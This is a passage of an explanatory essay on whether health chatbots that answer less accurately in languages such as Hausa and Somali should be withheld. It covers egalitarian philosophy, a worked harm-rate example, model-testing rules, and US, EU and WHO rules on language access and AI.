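Holding chatbots to "the same standard" could mean requiring the same accuracy everywhere, in which case a chatbot that is too unreliable for London is also too unreliable for Kano. It could also mean requiring a chatbot to be better than what its users would otherwise have. The same chatbot could then fail the standard in London, where a parent can call a nurse, but meet it in a village with no clinic.

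The second reading better predicts who will get hurt, but a company could abuse it, because almost any product looks acceptable if its seller gets to decide how bad the alternatives are. A cheap chatbot might also give a government an excuse not to hire health workers, which would keep the alternatives bad, though this is speculation.

### The case against withholding

People still need advice after a company switches off its chatbot. They may ask a neighbour, believe a rumour in a family group or do nothing. In the NOHARM tests, doing nothing was riskier than following the advice of any model. In the United States, about half of adults with limited English proficiency report facing at least one language barrier in health care, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). For them, following advice to ask a doctor may mean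 waiting for an interpreter or trying to explain symptoms without one.

Critics of withholding also object that equality is worth little if it comes from taking a benefit away. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* gives a philosophical version of this point, called the levelling-down objection. If it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, as some egalitarians believe, then removing an inequality must make things better in at least one way, however it is done. In Parfit's example, blinding everyone who can see, without helping anyone who is already blind, would make people more equal, but many find it impossible to believe that this would be good in any way.

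The objection is that egalitarians must see something good in the result of blinding people, even if they think doing so would be wrong overall. Parfit accepts that they can think it wrong, because most of them value other things besides equality. But Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about what makes an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

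Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection by denying that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. For example, many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if no change would make anyone better off. If they are right, inequality could also be bad without being bad for anyone.

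A chatbot company would be levelling down if it closed a good English service because it couldn't offer one as good in Hausa. English speakers would lose the service without any benefit to Hausa speakers. The same is true of a company that refuses to launch in any language until it is ready in all of them.

If the Hausa service does more good than harm, withholding only that service hurts people who are already worse off and widens the gap between them and English speakers, so even a strict egalitarian should object. If it does more harm than good, Hausa speakers are better off without it, and the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. Philosophical argument therefore can't settle whether to withhold it without evidence about what Hausa speakers would do instead of using it.

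Parfit describes egalitarians who object to inequality only when it is unjust, not because they think equality is good in itself. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be made better off, but not to have others made worse off. On this view, a company that sells its chatbot in Nigeria owes Hausa speakers better answers and should not make the English ones worse.

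Another view is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Parfit illustrates this with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child's well-being will be 20 and the other child's will be 10. If it moves to a suburb, they will be 25 and 9. The suburb gives the higher total (34 against 30), but a parent could reasonably choose the city because it is better for the child who is worse off. A developer with a fixed budget could likewise choose to improve its Hausa answers, even if the same money would fix more errors in English.

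### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a chatbot 10,000 health questions in one language and it gives harmful answers to 25% of them, or 2,500.

If the company withholds the service, everyone turns to another source. If that source gives harmful advice to 10% of them, 1,000 people get it, which is 1,500 fewer than with the chatbot. If the rate is 30%, 3,000 people get harmful advice, which is 500 more. Withholding makes no difference to the total if the other source's rate is 25%, the same as the chatbot's.

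Now suppose the company sends the riskiest fifth of the questions to health workers. These 2,000 questions are harder, and the chatbot would have answered 60% of them harmfully, which accounts for 1,200 of its 2,500 harmful answers. The other 1,300 are among the 8,000 questions it still answers. If the health workers mislead people on 5% of these 2,000 questions, they add 100 harmful answers, for a total of 1,400.

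| Option | Harmful advice if the other source misleads 10% | Harmful advice if it misleads 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers everything | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Withhold the service | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hand over the riskiest fifth | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Handing risky questions to health workers and letting the chatbot answer the rest is always better than letting it answer everything. It is also better than withholding the chatbot if the source people would use instead misleads them more than 14% of the time (1,400 out of 10,000). Below 14%, the company would do better to withhold the chatbot, whether or not it kept the handover to health workers. If it sent the 2,000 risky questions to health workers and everyone else to a source that misleads 10%, there would be 900 cases of harmful advice, the lowest total of any option.

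These results depend on the handover working. If the software picked the 2,000 questions to hand over no better than chance, handover would remove only 500 of the chatbot's harmful answers. The total would be 2,100, and handover would be better than withholding only if the other source misled people more than 21% of the time. If the software picked the questions well but nobody replied to half of those handed over, and 60% of the people left waiting came to harm, the total would be 1,950.

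The example treats all harm as equal, though a wrong dose for a baby is much worse than useless advice about a cold. It also assumes that the other source is equally reliable on easy and hard questions, but a neighbour who knows how to treat a mild fever may not recognise meningitis. A company can measure its chatbot's error rate with an audit, but it is less likely to know how often people's other sources mislead them, and the decision depends just as much on that figure.

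### Should untested models be off limits?

Gabriel and colleagues conclude their Hausa study by arguing that nobody should rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language unless someone has tested that class of model in that language.

The rule has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on whoever offers the model, and a small model that does well in tests could still qualify. It also avoids relying on good results in English or from a frontier model, which are weak evidence of how a small model will perform in Hausa. The small models in the study were compressed to run on ordinary hardware, so tests of the full versions might not have shown how the compressed ones would behave on a clinic's laptop.

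The rule's main weakness is that it exempts frontier models. The study has only four Hausa answers from one such model, and in the *HealMed* tests even leading models did worse in Zulu than in English. A frontier model is more likely than others to do well in a language it hasn't been tested in, but that isn't a good enough reason to rely on it for advice about a sick child. The rule would be safer if it covered every model.

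It also sets no minimum standard for a model's performance. Testing a model doesn't by itself show that it is safe, and a small test provides little evidence. Even if none of a model's answers to 12 questions were harmful, its true harm rate on similar questions could be as high as about 22%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, testers would need about 300 answers, none of them harmful.

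The test questions can also be faulty. A fluent speaker wrote the Hausa questions in the study, but the one about a traditional remedy for sickle cell disease used "agbo", a Yoruba word. The word apparently confused some models, so Gabriel and colleagues treat that question as the weakest in the set.

The hardest case for the rule is a clinic with no internet connection. The researchers say a frontier model has already met their standard, but the clinic can't reach it. If the clinic follows the rule, its staff may have to work from memory or printed guidelines, which is probably safer than relying on small models that were mostly wrong in Hausa. The clinic could also use a small model only to find passages in a printed Hausa guideline, so that health workers read text an expert has approved.

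### What US law requires

The most relevant US rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (current to July 20, 2026) requires covered organisations to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access to their services. Language help must be free, accurate and timely.

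A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most medical instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

The rule covers much of the US health system. It applies to organisations that receive federal funds, their contractors, programmes the government runs itself, such as Medicare, and health plans sold on the official insurance marketplaces (National Health Law Program, 2024). Recipients of federal funds can include hospitals, nursing homes and home health agencies, according to HHS, the US health department. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website is therefore likely covered. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public probably isn't, unless it receives federal health funds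 or works for an organisation that does.

Even for a hospital, it is unclear how the translation rule applies to chatbots. HHS describes machine translation as automated, text-based and instant translation between languages, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. That description seems to cover a chatbot that writes its answer in English and then translates it into Somali. If the chatbot writes directly in Somali, however, there is no original text for a translator to check the answer against. A hospital could then argue that only the general duty to provide accurate language help applies, although a patient could suffer the same harm either way.

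No translator can review thousands of live replies before patients see them. The rule is therefore easier to meet with prewritten replies, like MATRI's for emergencies, that a translator can approve in advance.

The evidence behind the rule is also dated. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when HHS proposed the rule in 2022, the agency said machine translation had improved but studies still found unacceptably high error rates. In the Seattle hospital's later tests, machine translation matched professionals in Spanish but failed badly in Somali. A rule that treats all languages alike may now be stricter than necessary for Spanish, but it is still badly needed for Somali.

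Another part of the same 2024 regulation prohibits covered organisations from discriminating through tools, AI or otherwise, that support decisions about patients' care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race or national origin, but the regulation doesn't require them to compare a tool's accuracy across languages.

### What has changed in the United States since 2025

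The federal government has withdrawn much of its other support for language access. President Trump's March 1, 2025, order designating English as the official language also revoked a 2000 order on access to government programmes for people with limited English. The Justice Department then rescinded its 2002 guidance on the subject, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025). In July 2025, the department told agencies to list their non-English services and plan to phase out "unnecessary multilingual offerings", the Washington Examiner reported.

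On November 12, 2026, the Justice Department went further, telling agencies in new guidance that they "should strive to operate solely in English" (quoted in Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The department is taking comments until January 11 (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the 2025 order and the memo that followed it bind federal agencies, not hospitals or other recipients of federal money. The order and memo could still affect what chatbots tell patients. Chatbots' answers in Spanish often cite US government pages. If agencies take those pages down, chatbots that search the web will have fewer reliable sources in Spanish.

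A change to civil rights enforcement affects hospitals more directly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS used to apply the law to policies with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it had ended liability for unintended effects, though it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent.

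Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives much worse advice in Somali than in English because nobody tested it in Somali. Under the old rules, HHS could have treated the unequal effect as a violation of Title VI. Now it would need evidence that the hospital meant to discriminate. Patients can't sue over the effect either. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that Title VI doesn't allow individuals to do so.

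LeadingAge also notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. Section 1557's specific duties on interpreters and translation remain. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity, but HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections that cover national origin. So the Somali-speaking patient's best legal argument is probably that the hospital failed to provide accurate language help. It is less certain how actively HHS will pursue such complaints while the rest of the government moves towards English only.

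### Medical device rules, the EU AI Act and WHO guidance

Medical device law could require evidence that a health chatbot is safe, but whether it applies depends heavily on what the maker says the product is for. US law treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but that exemption doesn't cover software for patients. It also exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. A company that presents its chatbot as a source of general information can argue that the chatbot isn't a device, even if millions of people use it to ask about their symptoms.

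The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's stated purpose. It requires a device's label and instructions to be in the official languages each member state chooses. A chatbot that qualified as a device could therefore need instructions in Romanian, but the regulation doesn't expressly require its maker to test the chatbot's Romanian answers. A regulator could still ask for such tests as part of the evidence that the device works for its intended users.

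The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Its stricter rules for "high-risk" systems cover medical devices that need an outside assessment and AI that triages emergency patients. The data behind these systems must suit the places where people will use them. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and, where appropriate, how well they work for particular groups.

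A regulator could treat Hungarian speakers as one of those groups, but the Act doesn't say so. A general chatbot that answers health questions may also fall outside the high-risk category, and the high-risk rules for medical devices had not taken effect by late 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess large-scale risks, but these duties don't include testing health answers in each language.

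The WHO comes closest to calling for audits that report results by language. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include those behind today's chatbots, advises governments to require independent audits after a model's release if many people use it. It says auditors should publish their results broken down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. Those examples don't include language, though it would fit, and the guidance isn't legally binding.
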